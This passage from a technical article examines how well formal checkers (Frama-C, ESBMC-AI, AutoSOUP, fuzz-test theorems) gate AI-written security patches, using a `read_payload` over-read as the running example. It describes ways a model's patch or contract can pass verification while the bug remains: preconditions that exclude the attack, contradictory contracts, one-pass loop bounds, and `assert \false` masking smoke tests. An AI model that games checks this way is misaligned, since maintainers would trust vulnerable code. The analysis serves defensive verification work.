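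Recent models make milder versions of this mistake. Misu and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on gpt-6.1-sol, 120 methods from the harder benchmark. It produced verified specifications for 74 percent of them, but the precondition admitted at least three quarters of the valid test inputs for only 50 percent. The second figure rose to 60 percent when the agent could see scores for its preconditions and postconditions while it worked. A better model can finish more proofs, but a successful proof does not reveal that the precondition is too strict.

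*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which models write specifications that leave out necessary limits on the input, so verifiers raise false alarms. These alarms waste time but don't let a bad patch through. A low proof rate may not be due to the contracts. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), giving the models' specifications to a stronger prover raised the success rate by about three percentage points.

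### Checked hints and unchecked assumptions

The gate leaves loop invariants to the model because the verifier has to prove them, so a wrong invariant only gets the patch rejected. For example, if the model writes `0 <= i < n` instead of `0 <= i <= n` for the loop in `read_payload`, the proof fails because the last pass raises `i` to `n`.

The model could even write `false` as the invariant. WP could then prove every assertion inside the loop, including the bounds, because any statement follows from a false one. But WP must also prove that the invariant holds when the loop starts, and it can't prove that for `false`. This is why Preguss deletes unproved invariants and why the gate requires a proof of every obligation. WP also has to prove `loop assigns` lines, assertions and postconditions, so the gate rejects a patch if any of these is false.

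Preconditions are different because WP checks them only where the function is called. Making one stricter can only make the function's own proof easier. In the spacecraft software, the model required an array to be writable although the function only read from it. This caused a false alarm, and an expert had to relax the condition. The analysis revealed the mistake because it included the caller.

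No function in CASP's 506 pairs calls another, so an unrealistic precondition is never checked against a caller. A high proof rate on isolated functions is therefore good evidence that a model can write loop invariants, but much weaker evidence that it can write preconditions.

### A caller's duty or a hidden defect

Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to write preconditions that rule out inputs leading to run-time errors. Their example is a function that sums the elements of an array and divides the result by `size`. When asked only for a complete contract, the model required `size > 0`, which prevents division by zero, but did not guard against overflow in the sum. With AutoACSL's instructions, it also included a limit that prevents the overflow.

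Whether such a limit is reasonable depends on the callers. For an array of 1,000 32-bit integers, a limit of two million per element would prevent the sum from overflowing. A program that averages temperatures stays far below that limit, so the precondition documents how people already use the function. File sizes in bytes will often exceed it, so in a program that averages them, the precondition describes a defect, and the function should add up the values in a wider type.

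Applied to the original `read_payload`, which has no length check, the same instruction could lead a model to write this:

```c
    requires pkt[0] <= len - 1 && pkt[0] <= cap;
```

WP can now prove the unpatched function because the contract supplies the two facts that used to come from the patch. A benchmark would count the function as fully proved, but the over-read is still there because nothing in the program forces the sender to stay within the limit.

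The same precondition would be fine in a program that checks the length field and drops malformed packets before calling `read_payload`. WP could then prove the condition at the call, and a second check inside the function would be redundant. Reviewers therefore can't judge a precondition from its wording alone and have to look for the code that makes it true.

Only the caller can guarantee that `len` bytes are readable, so that condition belongs in the precondition of `read_payload`. But the function can compare `pkt[0]` with `len` itself. If a function can check a value from outside the program, and no earlier code has checked it, the check belongs in the function's body rather than its precondition.

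A model that sees only the faulty function can't tell whether an earlier check exists, and the code can mislead it, as *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found for ACSL contracts written from incorrect programs. Preguss hides the callers from the model while it writes a precondition, so that the model doesn't tailor the condition to them. Preguss relies instead on later checks at the calls.

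If the analysis covers the whole program, these checks expose the bad precondition. The caller of `read_payload` gets its packet from `receive`, whose contract limits the number of bytes but not their values. WP can't prove that the first byte is small enough, so the obligation goes on the list for human review, next to the code that handles the network. If `read_payload` is a public library function, there may be no caller to analyse, and someone has to find the problem by reading the contract.

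Fuzzing can help that person. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) describes a tool that writes contracts for C++ code bases with millions of lines and validates them by fuzzing. For `read_payload`, a fuzzer could generate packets, pass them through the program's real entry point, and record every call that violates the precondition. With 4-byte packets, 252 of the 256 possible first bytes would violate the line above. A violation shows that the program relies on a condition it doesn't enforce, though it doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

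## Experiments in which a model patches code until a checker accepts it

To repair a flaw, a model has to change the code, whereas in the studies of contract writing it changed only the annotations until the verifier accepted them. Researchers have tested repeated patching and checking since 2023, with checkers of very different strength. In an early system, a patch could pass after the checker had followed each loop in the code only once. In a study from October 2026, the model had to prove that the patched program handles every input under 64 megabytes without a memory error.

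### ESBMC-AI

*A New Era in Software Security* (Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESBMC-AI, an early system that connects a language model to ESBMC, which checks C programs for memory errors and numeric overflows without needing contracts or loop invariants. When ESBMC finds an error, it produces a counterexample that lists the steps and values leading to the faulty line. ESBMC-AI puts the code and the counterexample into a prompt that experts have written for that type of error. The model returns a new version, ESBMC checks it, and the loop continues until ESBMC finds no error.

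One of the paper's examples shows why the counterexample helps. A program squares 456,533 and stores the result in a 32-bit integer, which can hold at most about 2.1 billion. GPT-3.5 wrote that the square was more than 208 billion, then wrote that it would fit. After the researchers gave it ESBMC's report of an overflow on that line, the model switched to a wider type, and the new version passed ESBMC's check.

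In the version of the paper published in 2025 under the same title, Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues report that models repaired about 31 to 37 percent of the errors without counterexamples. When the models were given counterexamples, the rate rose to 80 to 90 percent, though it was far lower for some types of error.

### How bounded model checking works

ESBMC doesn't need loop invariants because it examines only runs up to a chosen length. This method, bounded model checking, treats a run as a series of states. A state records the values of all variables and which instruction comes next. For runs of up to k states, the checker builds this formula:

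```
BMC(k) = I(s1)
         and T(s1, s2) and ... and T(s(k-1), sk)
         and (not φ(s1) or ... or not φ(sk))
```

`I(s1)` means the program can start in state s1, `T(s, t)` means one step leads from s to t, and `φ(s)` means state s contains no error. The formula therefore describes a possible run that contains an error. If an SMT solver finds values that make the formula true, those values are the counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, no run of up to k states contains an error.

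In practice, users usually limit the number of passes through each loop. The checker then replaces the loop with that many copies of its body. Suppose a program always receives packets of exactly 64 bytes and passes them to the unpatched `read_payload`:

```c
  unsigned char pkt[64], out[256];
  receive(pkt, 64);
  read_payload(pkt, 64, out, 256);
```

The first 63 passes of the loop read `pkt[1]` through `pkt[63]`, all inside the array. The 64th reads `pkt[64]`, one byte past the end. A checker finds the bug only if its limit is at least 64 passes.

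The message length in `read_payload` comes from a single byte, so the loop runs at most 255 times. A checker that allows for 255 passes covers every possible run, so its result is as strong as a proof with a loop invariant. If the length field had four bytes, the loop could run billions of times, and no solver could handle a formula with that many copies of the loop body.

Users can have the checker test whether the limit was high enough. It then adds an unwinding assertion, a condition that fails if the loop could continue, after the last copy of the loop body. Without this assertion, the checker ignores all longer runs and gives no warning.

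Tihanyi and colleagues ran ESBMC on the patches with the options `--unwind 1` and `--no-unwinding-assertions`. ESBMC then followed each loop for one pass and ignored any later passes, so it would accept the unpatched `read_payload` in the program above. They also limited each check to 10 seconds, so that programmers could use the tool while editing code or in a project's automatic checks. They had found the original errors with a search much more thorough than these checks, with no fixed limit on loop passes and up to 500 seconds per program.

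### Which errors the model repaired

The test programs came from FormAI, a collection of 112,000 C programs written by language models. Tihanyi and colleagues took 50,000 of them, and ESBMC found errors in 31,801. They used GPT-4o to write the patches, then selected 1,337 cases from eight types of error for human review. The original programs in this sample averaged 74 to 82 lines, depending on the type of error. The table gives the results after one attempt per program.

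| Type of error | Programs | Patches ESBMC accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 96% |
| Buffer overflow when reading a file with `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 91% |
| Buffer overflow when reading input with `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86% |
| Use of a null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80% |
| Overflow in an addition | 73 | 52 | 71% |
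| Memory that the program never frees | 187 | 91 | 49% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41% |

The percentages are calculated from the counts. For `scanf` and addition, the paper's figures are about one percentage point lower. Across all eight types, ESBMC accepted 1,044 patches (78 percent), rejected 237, and reached no verdict on the other 56.

The best and worst results both concern array bounds. Many of the lower-bound errors came from code like this, which reads a command and removes the newline at its end:

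```c
fgets(command, BUF_SIZE, stdin);
len = strlen(command);
command[len - 1] = '\0';
```

If `command` is empty, `len` is 0 and the program writes to `command[-1]`. The model only has to add a test for an empty string, which needs no calculation.

To fix an upper-bound error, a model must work out how large an index can get. GPT-4o and other models often just added one to a limit. In one case, ESBMC reported that the number of bytes received could exceed the last valid index of an 80-byte buffer. After the patch enlarged the buffer to 81 bytes, ESBMC reported the same error, because the program still used that number as an index without checking it. `read_payload` also has an upper-bound error, and its off-by-one patch fails similarly because it moves the limit without getting it right.

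ESBMC-AI handles one error at a time, and a repaired addition often feeds into a multiplication that then overflows. A second round for the multiplication raised the success rate for this type of error to 88 percent.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models can repair. For a gate, the quality of the check matters more than these rates, because a rejected patch wastes time and model fees, while a wrongly accepted one puts a vulnerability into the software. As with a test suite, each additional attempt is another chance for a bad patch to pass, here because its remaining error lies beyond the checker's bound.

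### AutoSOUP and the environment of one component

ESBMC-AI worked on small, complete programs. An operating system is far too large for a single formula, so engineers check one component at a time. For each component they write a unit proof, a small program that calls the component with all the inputs it should be able to handle. One for `read_payload` could look like this:

```c
void harness(void) {
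  int len = nondet_int();
  int cap = nondet_int();
  assume(1 <= len && len <= 64);
  assume(0 <= cap && cap <= 64);
  unsigned char *pkt = malloc(len);
  unsigned char *out = malloc(cap);
  assume(pkt != NULL && out != NULL);
  read_payload(pkt, len, out, cap);
}
```

`nondet_int` stands for an arbitrary integer, and `assume` makes the checker ignore runs where its condition is false. The checker also treats the packet's contents as arbitrary. A successful check therefore covers every packet and every destination of up to 64 bytes each, provided the loop bound is high enough.

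Allowing small arrays makes bugs easier to find. If `len` is 1, the first pass of the unpatched loop reads past the end of the packet, so even a checker that follows only one pass finds the error. The same is true of the off-by-one patch. With a fixed packet of 64 bytes, the checker had to follow 64 passes to find the same mistake.

Writing unit proofs by hand is slow. A report from Amazon's cloud division put the rate at 1,500 lines of code verified per person-month, according to Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOUP*. At that rate, a library of 30,000 lines would take one person 20 months. Their tool, AutoSOUP, writes unit proofs for C components automatically. It has to make three choices:

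- **Which functions to include.** AutoSOUP starts with a few and adds more as long as the checker can finish within its time and memory limits. It replaces the functions it leaves out with simple models.
- **How many passes to allow for each loop.** It raises the limit only for loops that affect whether a memory access is safe.
- **What to assume about the surrounding program.** It starts with very few assumptions, so the checker reports many errors, including some that can't happen. AutoSOUP then looks for a precondition that would rule out each error and checks it against the code that calls the component. If the callers satisfy the precondition, it becomes an assumption. If they don't, AutoSOUP has found a bug.

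The third choice can easily hide a bug. In an example from the paper, a function calls another function to get a record count `n`, then writes to positions 0 through `n`, which is one position too many. Suppose the array has room for ten records. If the unit proof assumes that `n` is below 10, the last write goes to position 9 at most and the check succeeds. If it allows `n` to be 10, the checker finds the out-of-bounds write to position 10. The right assumption depends on what the other function can return.

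In AutoSOUP, an ordinary program controls the process and gives a language model small tasks, such as working out what a piece of project-specific code does. Program-analysis tools check each answer before AutoSOUP uses it.

Amusuo and colleagues tested AutoSOUP on 177 components of four operating systems for embedded devices. It produced valid unit proofs and completed the verification for 93 percent of its targets, and exposed 66.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in the evaluation. It did better than the other tools in the comparison. For a gate, the share of vulnerabilities exposed matters more than the share of verifications completed, because a successful check is reassuring only if the same check would have failed on the bug. As with a contract, a maintainer can test this by first running the unit proof on the unpatched code to see whether it fails.

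The results also depend on the assumptions in each unit proof. AutoSOUP excludes programs whose threads or tasks share memory, because the underlying checkers assume sequential execution. This significantly limits its use on operating systems, where such sharing is common.

AutoSOUP doesn't write patches, but a unit proof could serve as the checker in a repair loop. The patch's author must not be able to change the proof, as with an approved contract. The gate would also have to keep unwinding assertions on, because a patch can add a loop or make an existing one run past the old unwinding limit.

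### From fuzz tests to theorems

Many open-source projects already have something close to a unit proof. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, continuously fuzzes open-source libraries, and each library in it has one or more fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short function that receives a series of bytes and passes them to the library. For `read_payload` it could be:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
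  unsigned char out[256];
  if (size < 1 || size > 2048) return 0;
  read_payload(data, (int)size, out, 256);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. A proof can use the same function as its specification, with the claim that it works for all inputs, not just the ones the fuzzer tried.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study that did this on a large scale with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. Its model Claude turned fuzz tests into theorems about the compiled programs and proved 239 of them, covering 123 libraries. Each theorem is about one entry point, meaning one fuzz test together with the library code it calls. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB. In words, each theorem has this form:

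```
For every input smaller than 64 MB:
if the compiled program starts with this input
in the modelled environment, it exits normally,
without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
```

An assertion here is a condition that programmers write into the code. The program stops if the condition is false. The environment is a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, whose instruction set is public. The program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Static linking puts the program and the library code it uses in one file, so the proof doesn't have to rely on libraries that the system would load later.

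The number of inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The 64 MB limit is also much less restrictive than a limit of one or even a hundred loop passes. A program that processes a 60 MB file one byte at a time runs its loop about 60 million times, and the theorem covers every pass. But an error that needs a larger input could remain. For example, a file size stored in a signed 32-bit integer overflows only when the file reaches two gigabytes.

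If a fuzz test can reach a bug in the library, the theorem for that test is false and has no valid proof. When such a bug blocked a proof, Claude patched the code and continued with the patched version. According to the Anthropic study, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, even though the libraries came from a project dedicated to fuzzing them.

For `read_payload`, the proof would fail on a 4-byte packet that begins with 200. Claude could add the length check and then prove the theorem for the new version. The theorem would therefore apply to the patched library, and people who use the official version would benefit only after the maintainers accept and release the patch.

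### What the theorems leave open

The theorem covers only the calls that the fuzz test makes to the library. The test above always provides a 256-byte destination. Suppose a patch checks `n` against `len - 1` but not against `cap`. Since `n` is never more than 255, the function can't overrun this destination, and the theorem is true. Another caller with a 32-byte destination would still have an overflow. Frama-C would reject the patch, because the contract allows any `cap`.

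The fuzz program for the library that returns a stream in chunks never makes the second read, so a theorem based on that program would also be true. The study covers 239 entry points in 123 libraries, or about two per library. A maintainer using such a theorem as a gate would have to review what the fuzz tests call, much as a Frama-C user reviews preconditions.

Reviewers also need to know how a theorem defines a memory-safety error. C source code shows where an array begins and ends, but compiled code mostly works with addresses. If the definition covered only accesses that make the processor stop the program, `read_payload` could copy 197 bytes of neighbouring memory, exit normally and still satisfy the theorem. EconoTimes lists memory-safety errors separately from crashes, so the property is meant to be stronger, but how much stronger depends on how the formal model tracks memory objects.

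Like the AlphaProof Code proofs, these proofs are about machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler. But most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model, and presents a first proof of this kind for an x86 program.

### What the proofs cost

The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of Anthropic's proofs, which are written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. At that size, they average about 750,000 lines per entry point. AlphaProof Code needed about 6.5 million lines for Signal, but Chaudhuri and colleagues proved much more complicated security properties of a single program. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the amount of Rocq that Claude wrote for the Anthropic project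 at a billion lines, which might include drafts and failed attempts.

Rocq's kernel checks these lines, so people need to review only the theorems and the models of the processor and Linux. A proof's length is an unreliable guide to the effort it took, because proofs about machine code contain many similar steps, and a short script can generate thousands of lines.

For a gate, the cost of the first proof matters less than the cost of repairing it whenever a patch changes the machine code. Proofs of source code are much smaller than proofs of machine code. Preguss's model fees averaged less than four dollars for each program it completed, though it also needed the experts' corrections. A difference of this kind could determine whether a volunteer project that receives several patches a day can afford a gate.

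Bounded checking can take even less computing time, but mainly because it checks less. ESBMC would need at most six days to examine 50,000 programs one after another at 10 seconds per check, and up to 289 days at the 500 seconds that Tihanyi and colleagues allowed for their thorough search. They ran that search on a rented server with 192 virtual processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory.

A project can combine the two. The model could run a 10-second check while it works on a patch, since a quick counterexample is the most useful feedback it can get. The gate would run the full proof only on the version the model submits.

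### What acceptance means

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified". People also mean many different things when they say that a checker accepted a patch.

| Check | What a passing patch has shown | Where an out-of-bounds access can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with a sanitizer | The sanitizer saw no error in the runs tried | On any other input |
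| ESBMC with ESBMC-AI's settings | No error within one pass of each loop | In later passes |
| A unit proof from AutoSOUP | No error within the chosen bounds and assumptions | In longer runs, or where an assumption is false |
| A theorem from a fuzz test | No error on any input under 64 MB | In calls that the test doesn't make |
| A Frama-C proof with bounds assertions | No error in any call that meets the precondition | In calls that break the precondition |

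These guarantees also assume that the tools work correctly and that their models match the real machine.

A fuzzer and a bounded checker can each find errors that the other can miss, so the table isn't simply a ranking from weak to strong. In the program that always receives 64 bytes, the off-by-one patch causes an error only if the first byte is 64, and only on the 64th pass. A fuzzer that sends 1,000 random packets has about a 98 percent chance of triggering it, while a checker that follows a single pass never will. But if an error occurs on the first pass and needs one particular four-byte value, a random packet triggers it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A bounded checker can find that error in a single run, because its solver computes the value from the code.

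When a full proof is impractical, it makes sense to use both a bounded checker, which covers all values in short runs, and a fuzzer, which tries a few values in runs of any length. If the bounded checker runs with unwinding assertions and they all hold, its result is no longer limited to short runs and depends only on the assumptions about the surrounding program.

Whether a theorem from a fuzz test is stronger than a Frama-C proof depends on the program. The theorem covers the compiled program from the moment it starts, so it doesn't depend on an unverified caller. The Frama-C proof covers only the source code but applies to every caller that meets the contract. The theorem is more convincing for a finished application with a few well-defined inputs. A contract is more useful for a public library, because the library has callers its maintainers have never seen.

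### Whether the patches preserved behaviour

None of these checks shows that a patched program still works as intended. ESBMC looks for errors such as overflows and invalid pointers. The theorems require a normal exit, and a library function that does nothing but return can satisfy them.

Tihanyi and colleagues had human reviewers check whether the patches changed the program's behaviour. According to the 2025 paper, at least three experts examined each of the 1,337 patches, while the 2023 version gives the minimum as one. They report that all 160 accepted patches for `scanf` were correct and left the program's behaviour unchanged, but they give no separate figures on behaviour for the other types of error.

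They also measured how many independent paths each program had before and after the patch, since a large change can mean that the model rewrote or deleted something. For `fscanf`, the average rose from 4.61 to 5.62, about what one added `if` would produce. This measure can flag a suspicious patch, but it misses changes such as swapping two variables, which can leave the number of paths the same.

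Even for a good patch, unchanged behaviour can be hard to define. In the `fgets` example, the original program always removes the last character of a command, while the patched version removes it only if it is a newline. If the input ends without a newline, the original turns "exit" into "exi", while the patched version keeps the whole word. The new behaviour is better, but a test that requires identical output would reject it.

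AutoSOUP produced no patches, so there were none to check for changed behavior. In the Anthropic study, the theorem doesn't specify the library's output, so it can't show whether a patch preserved the library's behavior. Maintainers who receive such a patch should at least run the library's existing tests on it. The tests would probably catch a function that returns immediately, but they could miss a change in a case they don't cover.

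## Contracts that rule out the bug by assumption

A Frama-C proof of `read_payload` covers only the calls that meet its precondition. A program can therefore pass the gate and still read or write out of bounds if the precondition excludes the attacker's packet, preconditions contradict each other, an unverified caller breaks the precondition, or the proof relies on a false contract for a library function. In all these cases the verifier works correctly and every formula it proves is true, so a better solver wouldn't reveal the error.

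### A precondition that excludes the attack

An instruction like AutoACSL's, to exclude inputs that cause run-time errors, can lead a model to the precondition that lets WP prove the unpatched `read_payload`:

```c
    requires pkt[0] <= len - 1 && pkt[0] <= cap;
```

This is the weakest precondition that keeps the unpatched loop in bounds, given the array lengths in the rest of the contract. A tool that turns unproved obligations into preconditions will therefore tend to produce it too.

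Suppose the caller is a network handler that passes on any first byte:

```c
void handle_client(void) {
  unsigned char pkt[64], out[256];
  int got = receive(pkt, 64);
  if (got < 1) return;
  int n = read_payload(pkt, got, out, 256);
  if (n > 0) reply(out, n);
}
```

The 4-byte packet that starts with 200 still causes the over-read, and 137 of the 197 leaked bytes come from past the end of the array. The argument for the gate holds only if every caller meets the precondition, and `handle_client` doesn't.

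WP reports the failure at the call if the project also verifies `handle_client`. Otherwise someone has to spot the error by reading the contract. A gate could help by flagging for human review every precondition that depends on a buffer's contents rather than on lengths and addresses. Some of these will be legitimate, since a C function that takes a string normally requires it to end with a zero byte.

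### Preconditions that contradict each other

The patched `read_payload` either copies the message or rejects it. A model that tries to describe both outcomes could write:

```c
    requires pkt[0] <= len - 1;
    requires pkt[0] > len - 1;
```

ACSL has a different keyword, `assumes`, for a condition that applies to only one case. Written as `requires` lines, both conditions must hold in every call, which is impossible. WP can therefore prove the unpatched function, but the proof is vacuous because it applies to no call. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) gives a plainer example, in which a function returns its argument `x`. The contract requires `x` to be both negative and positive, and states that the result is 42. WP proves all three obligations.

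Verifying a single caller would reveal a precondition that no caller can meet. But a function at the top of a program, or a public function in a library, may have no caller in the analysis.

Frama-C's WP plugin uses smoke tests to detect contradictory preconditions. For each function, WP tries to prove `false` from the preconditions. If a solver succeeds, the preconditions contradict each other, and WP reports a failed smoke test. WP also places smoke tests in branches, in loops and after calls, where a proof of `false` means that no run allowed by the contracts can reach that point.

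Smoke tests are off by default, so the gate has to set the option `-wp-smoke-tests`. According to Frama-C's manual for WP, the solver gets two seconds per test unless the user changes the limit, and a test without a result counts as passed. The gate can therefore miss a contradiction when a smoke test times out, whereas it rejects the patch when an ordinary obligation times out. A busy machine makes both kinds of timeout more likely, so the smoke tests need a generous time limit.

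The French company Thales used smoke tests while verifying a virtual machine for smart cards, with over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of ACSL. Blanchard and colleagues report that WP generated 2,350 smoke tests, which added about 20 minutes, or 8 percent, to a proof run of more than four hours. The tests failed in 37 cases, all because of dead code that the engineers could justify. With a time limit of one second instead of two, WP missed five of these failures, and raising the limit to as much as ten seconds revealed no others.

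One ordinary call can show that the preconditions are consistent, which passing a smoke test doesn't do. If every precondition holds when a test calls `read_payload` with a 16-byte destination and a 4-byte packet that starts with 3, the preconditions can't contradict each other.

Smoke tests can also expose the line that limits `pkt[0]`, but only in the patched function. The unpatched function passes because a packet can start with 0, which makes the line consistent with the rest of the contract. In the patched function, the line means that `n > len - 1 || n > cap` can never be true, so `return -1` is dead code. The smoke test in that branch should fail, showing a reviewer that the contract already assumes what the patch is supposed to check.

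However, a patch could hide this result. Programmers can write `assert \false` in a branch to mark it as intentionally dead, and WP then skips the smoke test. WP still has to prove the assertion, but it can under this contract. A gate that lets the model write its own assertions should therefore forbid `assert \false` and anything equivalent.

AdaCore describes similar GNATprove warnings for preconditions and `pragma Assume` statements that are always false, and for dead code at branches. These warnings are also off by default, because each one needs a prover call of about a second. AdaCore's *Miscellaneous warnings reported by GNATprove* lists another warning, for a precondition that is "statically False". AdaCore also explains that a project can use the switch `-D` to turn most GNATprove warnings into errors. The gate can then reject the patch.

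### An unverified caller with the wrong capacity

Sometimes the contract is right and the caller is wrong:

```c
  unsigned char out[64];
  int n = read_payload(pkt, got, out, 128);
```

Suppose `pkt` holds a 200-byte packet whose first byte is 100. The patched function accepts the message because 100 is less than both 199 and 128, then writes 36 bytes past the end of `out`. The proof of `read_payload` is still valid, because it assumes that the caller provides 128 writable bytes. People who review only the contract can't find this error. The caller's author or reviewers might find it, and WP would if it analysed the caller.

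The remedy is to verify the callers too, up to the point where untrusted data enters the program. Each caller must either establish the precondition or require it of its callers. In the program above, the chain ends at `handle_client`, which takes no arguments and receives the packet itself. It has no precondition, so its code has to establish everything `read_payload` requires. In general, the function that first receives untrusted data shouldn't have a precondition about that data's content.

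If the analysis has a main function, WP also creates proof obligations for that function's preconditions. If there is no main function, or if the user sets `-lib-entry`, WP assumes the top function's preconditions hold. A gate should therefore list every function that has preconditions but no verified caller. In an application, this list is usually short enough for a person to read.

In a public library, the list includes every public function, and other people write the code that calls them. The maintainers can still give those people a contract that a program can check. Frama-C's plug-in E-ACSL translates an annotated C program into one that stops when a run violates an annotation and otherwise behaves like the original. *E-ACSL Plug-in* (Signoles, Desloges and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new program records the start and length of each memory block, so it can check `\valid` against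 the real size of the array.

In the example, E-ACSL stops the program as soon as it calls `read_payload`, because a capacity of 128 breaks the precondition. Any test that reaches the call therefore reveals the error, whatever the packet contains. A sanitizer would report nothing until a message longer than 64 bytes arrived.

Run-time checking covers only the calls that a test makes. E-ACSL's default way of tracking memory can more than double a program's memory use, so the tool suits test builds better than released software. E-ACSL can miss memory blocks if it translates only part of a program, and it wouldn't catch the earlier mistake with the `session` struct, where the false capacity stayed inside one block. SPARK projects can also check contracts at run time, with the compiler switch `-gnata`. AdaCore notes that Ada contracts were designed mainly for run-time checking.

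### A library function that breaks its contract

Even a verified caller can be wrong if its proof relies on a false contract. Suppose the source code of `receive` is unavailable, and someone has written this contract for it:

```c
/*@ requires \valid(buf + (0 .. size-1));
    assigns buf[0 .. size-1];
    ensures -1 <= \result <= size;
*/
int receive(unsigned char *buf, int size);
```

Suppose also that `receive` returns the packet's full length even when it stores only the part that fits. Linux's `recv` does this when a program sets the flag `MSG_TRUNC`. A client sends a 300-byte packet whose first byte is 200. `receive` stores the first 64 bytes and returns 300, which `handle_client` passes as `len`. The patched function accepts the message because 200 is below both limits, and it reads 137 bytes past the end of `pkt`.

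WP proved both `handle_client` and `read_payload`, but the caller still breaks the precondition because WP assumed the postcondition of `receive`. The project's proofs can't reveal this, but someone who knows the library or reads its documentation might notice it.

Smoke tests catch a false contract only if it also contradicts itself. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the contract of a function `incr` specifies that it adds one to a number but also that it changes no memory. With this contract, WP proves that a program returns 42 when the result should be 1. The smoke test after the call fails because no state of memory can satisfy both conditions. The contract of `receive` is false but consistent, so it passes the smoke test.

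E-ACSL can find a consistent but false contract once the real function can be run. In an example from Signoles and colleagues, a program declares a power function with the postcondition that its result is at least 1. When they add the actual code and compute 2 to the power of 64, the result overflows and E-ACSL reports that the postcondition failed. For `receive`, a test would have to send more than 64 bytes. Whoever writes the contract should therefore test it with unusual cases, such as an oversized packet, an empty packet and a closed connection.

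Frama-C comes with contracts for the standard C library, but by default the usual script for running E-ACSL leaves them out to save time, unless the user adds `-L`. If a function without source code has no `assigns` line, Frama-C generates one from the function's declaration and warns that doing so is unsafe, so a gate should treat that warning as an error.

### Testing the contract on the old code

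A patch gate has the old, faulty version of the function, so it can require that the proof fail for that version under the same contract and loop annotations.

Let P be the precondition, and let W_old and W_new be the weakest preconditions under which the old and new functions stay in bounds. The contract and the patch should satisfy both of these:

```
P ⇒ W_new
not (P ⇒ W_old)
```

The first line is the usual proof of the patch. The second means that at least one input meets the precondition and makes the old function read or write out of bounds. The table shows what WP would report for three versions of `read_payload` under three contracts.

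| Version | Sound contract | Contract that limits `pkt[0]` | Contract with `cap < len` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | Read and write unproved | Proved | Read and write unproved |
| Off-by-one patch | Read unproved | Proved | Proved |
| Correct patch | Proved | Proved | Proved |

Under the contract that limits `pkt[0]`, WP proves all three versions, so a proof can't distinguish the correct patch from the original bug. The proof of the unpatched function shows that the contract is faulty, and the gate should send it back to a person. WP would also prove all three versions if the preconditions contradicted each other.

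The last column shows an error that the basic test misses. A model might add `cap < len` to the contract after seeing a program with a 64-byte packet buffer and a 32-byte destination. The unpatched function still fails, as it should. But the off-by-one patch passes, because `n <= cap` and `cap < len` together imply `n <= len - 1`. A caller with a 4-byte packet and a larger destination could still read one byte too far. The gate can catch this by testing the contract on slightly wrong patches as well as on the old code.

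The gate also has to check which obligation fails. Suppose the contract limits `pkt[0]` to `len - 1` but not to `cap`. The proof of the old function then fails only at the write. A patch that compares `n` with `cap` and ignores `len` would pass, and the reported over-read would remain. The maintainer should note which access the report concerns, and the gate should require the old function's proof to fail at that access.

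A proof can also fail because a hint is missing or a solver ran out of time. The gate can largely rule out a missing hint, because the same annotations are enough to prove the patch. For firmer evidence, it can run the packet from the vulnerability report through the old program with E-ACSL and the RTE plug-in's assertions. If the program stops at the assertion for `pkt[i + 1]`, the packet meets the precondition and causes the over-read, which proves the second line of the formula. If the program stops at the precondition, the contract excludes the attack. With a 4-byte packet and the 256-byte destination in `handle_client`, the program would stop at the precondition whether it was the line that limits `pkt[0]` or `cap < len`.

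Testing the old code doesn't detect an unverified caller or a false library contract, because in those cases the contract of `read_payload` is right and the old function fails as it should. It also doesn't detect a contract that admits the reported packet but excludes another that triggers an undiscovered flaw. If the patch adds a parameter, someone first has to add it to the old function so that the new contract fits.

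A new function has no old version, but the gate can create a faulty one by deleting a length check. If WP still proves that version, the check may be redundant, or the contract may assume what the check is supposed to establish.

### How often model-written specifications go wrong

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* applies much the same test to contracts written by models. Three models wrote ACSL contracts for 903 failed C solutions to programming-contest problems. The models saw the problem statement and the program but were not told that the program was wrong. A contract that matches the problem statement should make the proof fail.

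Of the 1,730 contracts without syntax errors, 185 (11 percent) let Frama-C verify the faulty program. The researchers used E-ACSL to check the contracts against test cases. They classified 111 of the 185 as misled, meaning the contract followed the faulty code, and the other 74 as too weak to expose the error.

A failed proof was poor evidence that a contract was good. Of the 1,545 contracts that made the proof fail, only 676, or 44 percent, matched the problem statement according to the tests. The rest were wrong or impossible to classify reliably. Frama-C also failed to prove most of the correct programs, with only 277 of 1,500 attempts leading to a proof when the models received the same information about them. A gate for patches has better evidence because it requires the proof to fail for the old function and succeed completely for the new one under the same contract. The percentages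 don't carry over to a gate for buffer safety, because a contest program needs a much more detailed specification and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode.

Feedback from the verifier sometimes made the contracts worse. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, wrote the most faithful contracts after one round of repair, and their quality fell in later rounds. The researchers suggest that continued repair can move a contract towards the faulty code. This is a good reason to approve a gate's contract before the model starts on the patch.

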